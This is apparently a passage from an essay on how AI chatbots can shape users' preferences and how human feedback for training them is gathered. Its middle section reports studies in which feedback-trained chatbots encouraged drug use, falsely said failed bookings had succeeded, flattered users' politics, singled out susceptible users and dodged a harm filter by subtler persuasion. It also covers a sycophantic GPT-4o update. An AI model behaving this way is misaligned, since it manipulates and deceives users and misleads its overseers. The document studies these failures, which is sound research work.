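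*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on influence instead of a veto. At each step, it measures the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system and those expected under a baseline policy, and it caps the total over a period. A second cap limits how far preferences may move in a single step. This would let a chatbot say something useful to the daughter. But the caps depend only on distance, so a sound argument and a flattering falsehood count equally if they move her preferences equally far.

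### Is the incentive real?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training finds such strategies outside toy examples. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed and users reacted badly to hearing about it. In a third, users asked about politics and liked it when the chatbot agreed with them.

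Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. When only 2% of users in the first setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave everyone else sensible advice.

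Most of this is not preference change. Agreeing with a user's politics exploits a preference the user already has, and lying about a booking changes a belief. A fourth setting comes closer to the case of Bob. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because they wrote the good experience into the simulation.

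Their remedies only partly worked. Taking up to 75% of the training data from standard safety datasets barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the first setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot lying about bookings, but it then began talking users out of travelling, which was harder to detect. Training the chatbot to plan further ahead, over conversations of up to ten turns, produced no more harm than training it on one or two, because the training became too unstable. That may reflect the training methods of 2024 more than any lasting limit.

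Williams and colleagues had designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, but evidence from real users followed in 2025. In late April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Since the update combined several changes, it is uncertain how much of the behaviour was due to the feedback signal.

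*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing conversational models in production, reports a similar difficulty. The developers built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. They found these models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies.

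The largest study of real conversations concerns values more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over moral judgements, or lead the user to hand over decisions that ought to express the user's own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which include the question about the parent. In some, Claude called a relative or partner "toxic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user cared about.

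In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. They acknowledge that people may simply want to defer to an adviser, and that deferring is not always bad for them.

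The case for an influence incentive in deployed systems is therefore only partly supported. Experiments have shown that chatbots can change opinions, and user feedback does reward some behaviour that might change them. But none of this work followed real users to test whether a system had learned to change their lasting values and earned better ratings as a result. Flattery may be the easier strategy for now, since it raises ratings without having to change users' values.

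### What makes a change legitimate?

People's values change all the time, often for the better, so a system that never affected them would be a poor teacher or therapist. If anything separates Diana from Bob, it must be how the change comes about or what the person thinks of it.

The philosopher Jon Elster studied one suspect kind of preference change in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference: a person unknowingly adjusts her wants to fit what is available. He distinguishes it from deliberately training yourself to want less, and from learning by trying both options. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the options return. For example, a daughter who gives up her job because she can't find a carer for her parent may come to say that she never cared much about the job.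 If she wants it back once a carer turns up, her indifference was probably an adaptive preference.

When people adapt their preferences to what an AI system offers, the system gains too. The fox spares himself some frustration, but Alice's assistant gets a better score when she comes to want only what it can easily provide. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives become part of what its users want, so that it appears to be serving them.

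Elster's idea doesn't cover Bob, who has not resigned himself to anything, since his new taste is for something he could always have had. Not every adapted preference is suspect, either. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many are rational, and that the way to tell is to ask how the person herself judges them.

According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Bob passes this endorsement test because he is delighted after his conversion. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that an illegitimate nudge may itself cause people to approve of it, so he required approval both before and after. Bob and Diana fail this stricter test because they object beforehand, and Derek fails because he objects afterwards. The person torn between cooking and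 teaching passes. The rule of unambiguous desirability is so strict because it extends Pettigrew's test from a single nudge to a whole policy.

The stricter test rules out some changes that people are glad of for the rest of their lives. Someone may be unable to see the point of a kind of music, a religion or parenthood until she has experienced it. If Taylor is right that finding new words for a want can change the want, a good conversation may also change what she wants in a way she couldn't have approved in advance, because she hadn't yet heard the new description. Asking for approval of the *process* is more reasonable. Diana could say on Sunday, when she is neither tired nor elated, that she wants to be nudged on Tuesday, while Bob would presumably say no if asked on a similar Sunday.

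Endorsement is also hard to measure. In the experiment on social media posts, the assistant shifted what people remembered having believed, so researchers need to record the earlier judgement before the influence begins. Later approval may not reveal the influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI that personalised its advice to people's circumstances changed their decisions, while their evaluations of the AI stayed much the same. Participants did report feeling more influenced, so asking about influence directly may reveal something that a satisfaction rating misses. Sharma and colleagues describe some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, with one cluster of complaints being that "it wasn't me". Such regret is useful evidence, but it misses people who are still too influenced to feel it.

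*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays by Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her provisional account bases legitimacy on self-determination, meaning roughly that the person has a hand in directing the change, and she acknowledges that this doesn't settle every case. The account does distinguish two ways a chatbot could move a daughter towards reply A. The chatbot could tell her that professional carers are scarce where her mother lives, which she can check and weigh. Or it could bring every conversation back to how lonely her mother must be, because she rates those conversations highly. The second approach would probably stop working if she knew why the chatbot was doing it.

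The other error Ammann describes, preventing legitimate change, is easy to overlook because nothing seems to happen. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences its user, Charlie, had when he signed up. If he approved of unhealthy habits of thought then, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even though he might otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, since the chatbot will have kept his preferences from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same concern about societies: a system that keeps closely to people's past preferences becomes steadily less aligned with them as their norms change.

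### Is there a preference without the influence?

Several of these proposals compare what people want with what they would have wanted without the system. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a policy influences a person if it makes the likely course of her preferences different from what it would have been had the system done nothing.

A communitarian could reply that this baseline doesn't exist. If people form their wants through the language and practices they share with others, nobody has wants that predate other people's influence. Without the chatbot, the daughter's idea of what she owes her mother would still come from her family, her neighbours, and the films she has seen. Calling that development "natural" hides the pressure it can involve, as when a daughter's brothers have always told her that care is women's work.

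The objection is right that no preferences are free of social influence, but the definition doesn't require any to be. The baseline removes just the chatbot's influence, so it requires only that this influence can differ from zero. Researchers can estimate it with a randomised experiment, like those on writing assistants, even if every other source of a person's wants is social. People with and without the chatbot all have families, neighbours and a common language, so these influences cancel out in the comparison.

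The social character of wants does make the effect harder to measure, because people who don't use a chatbot still talk to people who do. Suppose the preferred emphasis on duty rises from 2 to 4, with 1.2 points of the rise coming from a person's own use and 0.8 from living among other users. If researchers take the chatbot away from scattered individuals, those people will settle at 2.8, and the researchers will measure an effect of 1.2 instead of 2. To measure the whole effect, they would have to withhold the chatbot from entire towns, and even that may be too late if everyone in the country already uses it.

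They must also decide what to compare the system with. Researchers who study whether social media platforms amplify certain content have compared a platform's ranking with posts in chronological order, random recommendations, other ranking systems, and no platform at all, and they still disagree about which comparison is right. A chatbot might be compared with its previous version, a search engine, or a conversation with a friend, and each comparison gives a different estimate of how much the chatbot changed people. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of life. This concedes a real point to the communitarian about which comparison to make, but any of these comparisons still separates the system's influence from other influences.

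Comparing the daughter's preferences with and without the chatbot doesn't show which one the system should serve. If she would have preferred 2 without the chatbot and prefers 4 with it, the chatbot caused the difference of 2, but that change may have been good. Her brothers may have been wrong, and the chatbot may have been the first to tell her what other families do. A company that always corrected back to the preference she would have had without the chatbot would be siding with whoever had influenced her first.

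There is still a reason to be more suspicious of the chatbot's influence than of a neighbour's, and communitarians could accept it. Neighbours who persuade one another have to live with the result, and each can be persuaded in turn. But training a chatbot on its users' approval may favour any change in them that raises its score, even one they could not defend to each other. This objection to the training objective would apply even if nobody could say exactly what the users would have wanted without the chatbot's influence.

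The communitarian objection is strongest when the system helps form a common view, as an AI mediator would in a town working out its position on family care. Researchers could hold other meetings without the mediator and find, say, that it shifts support for reply A by ten points. That would be a sound estimate of the mediator's effect. But as with any two meetings that reach different results, neither result would show that the other was mistaken.

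## How should feedback be collected if collecting it helps to form preferences?

Any way of asking raters to compare reply A (duty to family) with reply B (personal plans) can affect their answers, so a company can't completely avoid influencing them. It has to decide which influences it can justify, and that depends on what it wants the labels for.

### What is a rater's label for?

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. On the extension model, raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers don't have time to judge, and the designers may overrule labels they disagree with. On the evidence model, labels give designers a reason to believe something, either about a fact (is this drug dose correct?) or about what the public thinks (would people find this offensive?). On the authority model, raters settle the question, and the company has a reason to comply because of who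 they are. A lone rater doesn't have this authority, but Coyne thinks a group can have it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has consented to their decision.

The first three columns below follow Coyne, and the last works out what each role implies about influence.

| Role of the rater | Who should label | How to treat disagreement | Does influence spoil the label? |
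|---|---|---|---|
| **Extension** | People who judge as the designers would | As error | Not if it comes from the designers, since teaching their standards is the purpose |
| **Evidence about facts** | People with relevant knowledge | As error | Yes, unless it gives raters better information |
| **Evidence about public opinion** | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | As part of the answer | Yes, if the aim is to learn what people think now |
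| **Authority** | A random, representative group | By a fair rule, such as majority vote | Not if it comes from fair discussion among the members, but yes if the designers steer them |

Suppose half the residents at a town meeting favour option A beforehand and 75% favour it afterwards. A company measuring current opinion in the town would be wrong to report 75%, since most residents weren't at the meeting. Shared influence also weakens evidence about facts. If 101 raters each judge a drug dose correctly 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all rely on one leaflet, the majority is only as reliable as the leaflet.

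If the residents have authority to decide, discussion is a proper way to use it, just as a parliament debates before voting. The 75% is then a decision, and its difference from the earlier 50% isn't evidence of an error. But the people who stayed at home haven't acquired the view the others formed together. The residents' authority can give the company a reason to follow the meeting's decision on behalf of those absent, but it doesn't make that decision what they want.

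In a middle case, a company may want evidence of what the public would think after discussion, as in Deliberative Polls, so discussion is part of the measurement.

Coyne argues that a company can't consistently claim that raters have authority while training them to agree with it. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI were open about using the extension model, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. An applicant who shared the researchers' views on everything except family duty would fall below that mark if 30% of the test concerned family duty. Screening for agreement is reasonable when raters stand in for the researchers, but it would disqualify them as representatives of the public. Coyne also warns that a company may say the public or the experts decided when it kept most of the control itself, making them seem responsible for decisions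 they didn't have the power to make.

Coyne recommends splitting the task and using a different procedure for each kind of question. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, extension and authority can both be appropriate, but evidence cannot. The question about the parent is plausibly of this kind. If so, the company can choose an answer and take responsibility for it, or hand the decision to people with standing to make it, but pooling the opinions of whichever contractors it happened to hire does neither.

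### Teaching raters the rule that the algorithm assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues propose, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changing how people answer so that their labels fit the algorithm's assumptions. Participants played a computer game in which a van gains 50 points for reaching its destination and one for each coin, but loses 50 for hitting a sheep and at least one for each move. They then compared pairs of short routes.

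An algorithm that learns from these comparisons relies on a rule for how people make them. The rule may be that people prefer the route with more points so far, or the one that comes closer to the best possible play. Suppose one van spends three moves collecting three coins while another drives three squares towards its destination. The first has 0 points and the second has −3, but the second may have played better. If the rule is wrong, the algorithm will incorrectly infer what people value.

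The researchers tried several ways of moving people towards each rule. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the target rule, first in a control group and then in the group they tried to influence.

| Intervention | Points so far | Closeness to best play |
|---|---|---|
| **Show the relevant figures beside each route (39 to 43 people per group)** | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| **Teach the rule (10 per group)** | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
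| **Teach the rule, then switch to a different game (10 per group)** | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| **Change only the question (9 per group)** | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing people the figures works only in an experiment, because in practice nobody knows the true scores. Changing the question takes almost no effort, and asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices about ten points towards the first rule. Most of the interventions also helped the algorithm learn a scoring rule that led to good play, though teaching people to count the points scored so far in the original game did not.

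Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying values. The experiments can't really test this, because everyone learned the value of coins and sheep from the researchers and so had no values of their own that the training might have altered. The groups that learned a rule also answered a different question from the control group, such as which path had the highest score so far, which a person can answer correctly without having a preference.

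One result suggests that people can learn to follow a rule in their choices without being convinced by it. People who had learned to count points so far rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 out of 7 on average, yet three quarters of their choices followed it. Those who had learned to judge by the best possible play rated their rule at 6.3. So the first group may well have kept their values through the training, even though their labels no longer fully reflected them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that the interventions may also have taught people more about the points. They expect this effect to be small, because better knowledge of the points should have made choices fit both rules more closely, and it didn't.

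A family dilemma has no set table of points, and the rule for judging replies to it is itself a view about what matters. A rater who must say which reply has the better immediate outcome for the user has to set aside what the user will think in ten years. After several months of this, she might start to judge her own choices by their immediate outcomes. Testing this would require follow-up questions and a comparison group of untrained raters.

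Participants who learned a rule also took about twice as long as those who didn't. The researchers discarded data from 19 of 49 people in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first question experiment because of poor understanding or attention. The benefit for chatbots is uncertain too, because most of them learn from comparisons of single replies, where the competing rules are largely the same.

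Under this approach, engineers decide what a good judgement looks like and may do so for their own convenience. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that one might want people to follow a rule because it makes learning easier or needs less data. They chose the wording of their questions by voting among themselves. In Coyne's terms, this approach is extension, and it is defensible if the engineers take responsibility for the rule. Presenting the resulting labels as what the public independently prefers would be misleading.

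### Letting people correct what the system infers

A choice doesn't show the reason for it. A rater may pick one response because she believes in family duty, because its tone is warmer or because it is shorter, and a reward model has to infer the reason. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people see and change these inferences.

In their method, a language model first gives reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. For moral dilemmas, these include "social harmony", "tradition adherence" and "privacy". The language model then judges which options score higher on each dimension, and the researchers use its judgements to find the matching directions in the numerical representation that the preference model learns from. After each choice, the person sees the three inferences that the choice most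 strongly suggests, for example, that she likes one quality and is indifferent to another. Depending on the version, she can keep or remove each inference, or move it along a five-level scale. The final model combines her choices with her corrections.

The researchers tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the models predicted each one from that person's other choices. A model limited to the named dimensions was 8.1 percentage points more accurate on dilemmas, and 6.8 on films, than one limited to the same number of random dimensions. This gain required no corrections from participants. Letting people keep or remove inferences added 4.5 points on dilemmas but nothing on films. The five-level scale added 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films.

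In the film condition where keeping or removing inferences didn't improve the predictions, people still preferred the profile built with their corrections. So approval of a profile is weak evidence that it is accurate. The choice blindness experiments also suggest caution, since people often accepted a false account of a choice they had just made. Researchers could test whether people accept false inferences by inserting a few at random and counting how many of them get removed.

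The panel of inferences may also affect later choices. If a participant reads after her third choice that she cares about tradition, she may choose more traditionally from then on. Her corrections would then predict her later choices better, partly because the panel had changed those choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to choose without seeing any inferences, so comparing the groups' choices on the same dilemmas could reveal this effect. Asking everyone to choose again a week later, without the panel, would show whether the effect lasted.

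This method treats a label as an ambiguous clue that the rater helps to interpret. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, she can say that she chose A for its tone and that the system shouldn't conclude anything about duty. But the language model supplies the vocabulary. A daughter who feels she owes her mother care may accept "tradition adherence" as the closest description available and begin to think of her concern as a matter of tradition. If Taylor is right that finding words for a want can help settle what it is, the names of the dimensions matter a great deal. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the language model's biases. Letting people add or rename dimensions would give them some control over the vocabulary.

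The method is fairly quick, and half the participants finished the session on dilemmas in about 14 minutes or less. Its value for chatbot training is less certain because the experiments with people covered only dilemmas and films. The researchers also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot replies, but these captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with 15% for moral dilemmas.

### Letting a group deliberate first

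The public can also help write the principles that a model follows. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges replies by written principles, so the company needs fewer human labels. Anthropic's staff chose the original principles. For Collective Constitutional AI, which Saffron Huang and colleagues described in 2024, the company and a non-profit partner asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals online.

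Coyne thinks this probably combines authority with evidence. The public, not the designers, chooses the principles, and the language model extends the public's judgement to new cases. But participants mostly voted alone, so the project gathered public input without much deliberation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that such projects produce principles too vague to apply consistently, such as "The AI should be fun". "Respect family ties" would have the same problem, because someone has to decide whether it favours A, and in practice the language model would decide.

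A later project, Moral Graph Elicitation, involves more reflection. As Edelman and colleagues describe it, a language model interviews each participant about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who begins by quoting the Bible may end by saying that the girl should be able to consult trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser, and the project combines their judgements into a graph to find the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

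Interviews should be fair, but a participant can find an interview fair and still leave with a value that the interviewer helped to form. The interviewer steers people away from slogans and towards considerations of a certain kind. This may uncover the value behind a slogan. But a believer who says that scripture forbids something may mean exactly that, and the procedure does not allow an answer in that form. Randomly assigning participants to interviewers with different instructions would show how much the values depend on the interviewer.

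The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups and had some success in bringing their opinions together, aims more directly at agreement. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and what it means for people's autonomy. As Zaghouani (2026) explains in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that a system that optimises for it may conflict with people's freedom to reach their own understanding by exchanging reasons. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly objects that the machine gives people a secondary role.

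The objection matters for the claim that discussion can be part of what people want, which was most plausible when members wanted to keep to a view *because* they had worked it out together. If a machine searches for the wording most likely to win approval, members may agree with the statement without having worked much out, and a vague statement may win because everyone can read their own view into it. But the objection doesn't rule out machine mediation. Human mediators also look for wording that people can accept, and participants in the Habermas Machine experiments criticised the drafts before the final version. The strength of the objection depends on whether those criticisms could change the substance of the statement, and whether the group could end by recording a disagreement.

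Zaghouani proposes scoring draft statements by more than approval:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure.

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects each cluster of opinions, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it leaves out important criticisms. The weights α, β, γ and δ set how much endorsement, coverage, diversity and erasure count. Suppose the statement "Families should support one another" has an endorsement of 0.9 and an erasure of 0.6, because it ignores residents who think a child's life is her own. A second statement records both the majority view and these residents' dissent, and has an endorsement of 0.7 and an erasure of 0.1. If α is 1 and the two statements have equal coverage and diversity, the first scores higher when δ is below 0.4 and the second scores higher when δ is above 0.4.

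Whoever sets δ therefore decides whether the town appears united. Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree in advance on ranges for the weights. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and people would have to ratify the final text. Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole.

Deliberation is expensive. Zaghouani budgets $12 to $15 an hour for each participant. At $15, an hour's discussion among eight residents costs $120, and 100 such groups cost $12,000, excluding organisers' pay. If a careful comparison takes a lone rater three minutes, the 800 hours those participants spend in discussion would instead produce 16,000 labels. It therefore makes more sense for groups to discuss a few principles or hard cases than every pair of replies.

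Even then, the organisers have considerable power. They choose the question, the briefing materials, the experts and the people they invite, and the company decides whether to follow the result. A group could have a fair discussion of A and B without learning that the company had ruled out a third reply. To limit this power, an independent body could set the agenda, and the company could publish beforehand how far the decision will bind it.

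### Looking beyond preferences

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong foundation for AI alignment, so better ways of collecting them won't be enough. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards.

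People already judge human advisers by shared standards. A good family counsellor asks about money, health and siblings, mentions options the client has missed, and leaves the decision to the client. She doesn't base her advice on the fact that 75% of people would move home. Raters could judge whether a reply meets standards like these, and both replies in a pair might fail. A label would then be a judgement about a shared norm and depend less on the rater's own view of family duty.

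Judging a chatbot by the standards of its role relies less on raters' preferences, but people can still disagree about what the role requires. Counsellors in different communities don't agree on how strongly to remind a client of her duties, and there is no long tradition of how chatbots should behave. A company that defines its chatbot as a companion rather than an adviser has already changed the standards raters should use. So it matters that people outside the company help define the role.

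Edelman and colleagues, who include Tan Zhi-Xuan from the earlier paper, extend the criticism to institutions as well as AI systems. They object that a list of preferences mixes values with habits, addictions and social pressure, and leaves out the reasons behind the preferences. They also object that written principles have too little structure. For example, when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to "be helpful" doesn't determine whether an assistant should give them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts.

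They want "thick models of value", which specify what form a value must take without listing the correct values. A model might include only considerations that are part of living well, and exclude things that are only means, such as wealth. It might require a link to a real social practice, check whether a value holds up across different people and situations, or test whether one value improves on another by correcting an omission. For the rater who picks A, the record would include that she values caring for her mother as part of being a good daughter. That would help a system work out what she would think of paying for a professional carer, which it couldn't do from her label alone.

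Edelman and colleagues argue that nobody can avoid such assumptions. One could ask people to make endless comparisons, and choosing the ones that would reveal whether someone has integrity requires some idea of what integrity is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks plain comparisons are neutral, but it doesn't show that a thicker set of assumptions is better. Whoever decides what counts as a value can exclude someone's deepest conviction as a slogan or as only a means to something else. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and it would need philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers.

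*Constructive Alignment* proposes governing how preferences develop. Its model separates what the AI system does from the "interaction structure", which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions control this structure. The next state of the world and of a person's preferences and beliefs depends on both the system's actions and the interaction structure. Two companies using the same chatbot could therefore change people in different ways because their rating forms differ.

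Besides the caps on influence described earlier, *Constructive Alignment* proposes four requirements. A system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. She should endorse what happened when she looks back. The system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Some of these rules would work better together than alone. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, would pass the test of looking back but fail the rule about factual beliefs. But no rule about facts will settle how much a daughter owes her mother, and the limit on inner conflict could even do harm in her case. If her career conflicts with her sense of herself as a daughter, a system could reduce the conflict by talking her out of either one, even though she may be right to feel torn.

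All of this is still a mathematical sketch, with no experiments. It doesn't specify how to measure inner conflict, or how much inner conflict or other change to allow. Someone would have to set those limits for millions of people. If the company sets them alone, it will be responsible for limiting how much it shapes preferences, and it will also have a more precise way to shape them.

### When plain labels are enough

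Ordinary comparisons are cheap to collect, and they work well where anyone can tell which option is better, as when contractors taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Only a very strong influence on raters would reverse the majority on such pairs, so elaborate procedures would add expense without changing the results much.

Collecting more plain labels can also make up for some of the detail they lack. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, corrections helped most after the first few choices, and a model that used only the choices caught up as choices accumulated. This supports collecting more labels where the same considerations recur. More labels don't help when they depend on a story or a question that every rater saw.

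A less obvious argument for pairwise comparisons is that they give designers fewer opportunities to influence what a rater says she values. Every alternative gives someone new ways to affect the answer, whether through training, the names of the dimensions, an interviewer's prompts or a meeting's agenda. A rater who compares two replies can reject one without fitting her reason to the categories on a form. Her choice provides little information, but she can make it without accepting anyone else's description of her values. The comparison still isn't neutral, because someone chose the two replies and wrote the instructions.

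For many questions, then, a company should keep plain labels, with varied presentation and some repeated items as checks. It can save deliberation for the few principles on which people disagree about what matters. Plain labels are useful there too. If residents have agreed that a chatbot should mention duty but leave the decision to the user, raters can check whether its replies do so. People who weren't at the meeting and haven't heard the arguments can also compare the new replies with the old ones, which would show the company how far the decision has moved from what the rest of the town accepts.

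Deciding how to classify each question also gives the company power. Coyne thinks designers may reasonably settle matters of style themselves, and a company could treat the choice between A and B as one between a warm tone and a businesslike one. It would then not have to ask whether anyone outside the company had standing to decide what its chatbot tells people about their parents. People outside the company therefore need a way to challenge how it classifies a question, as well as the answer it gives.
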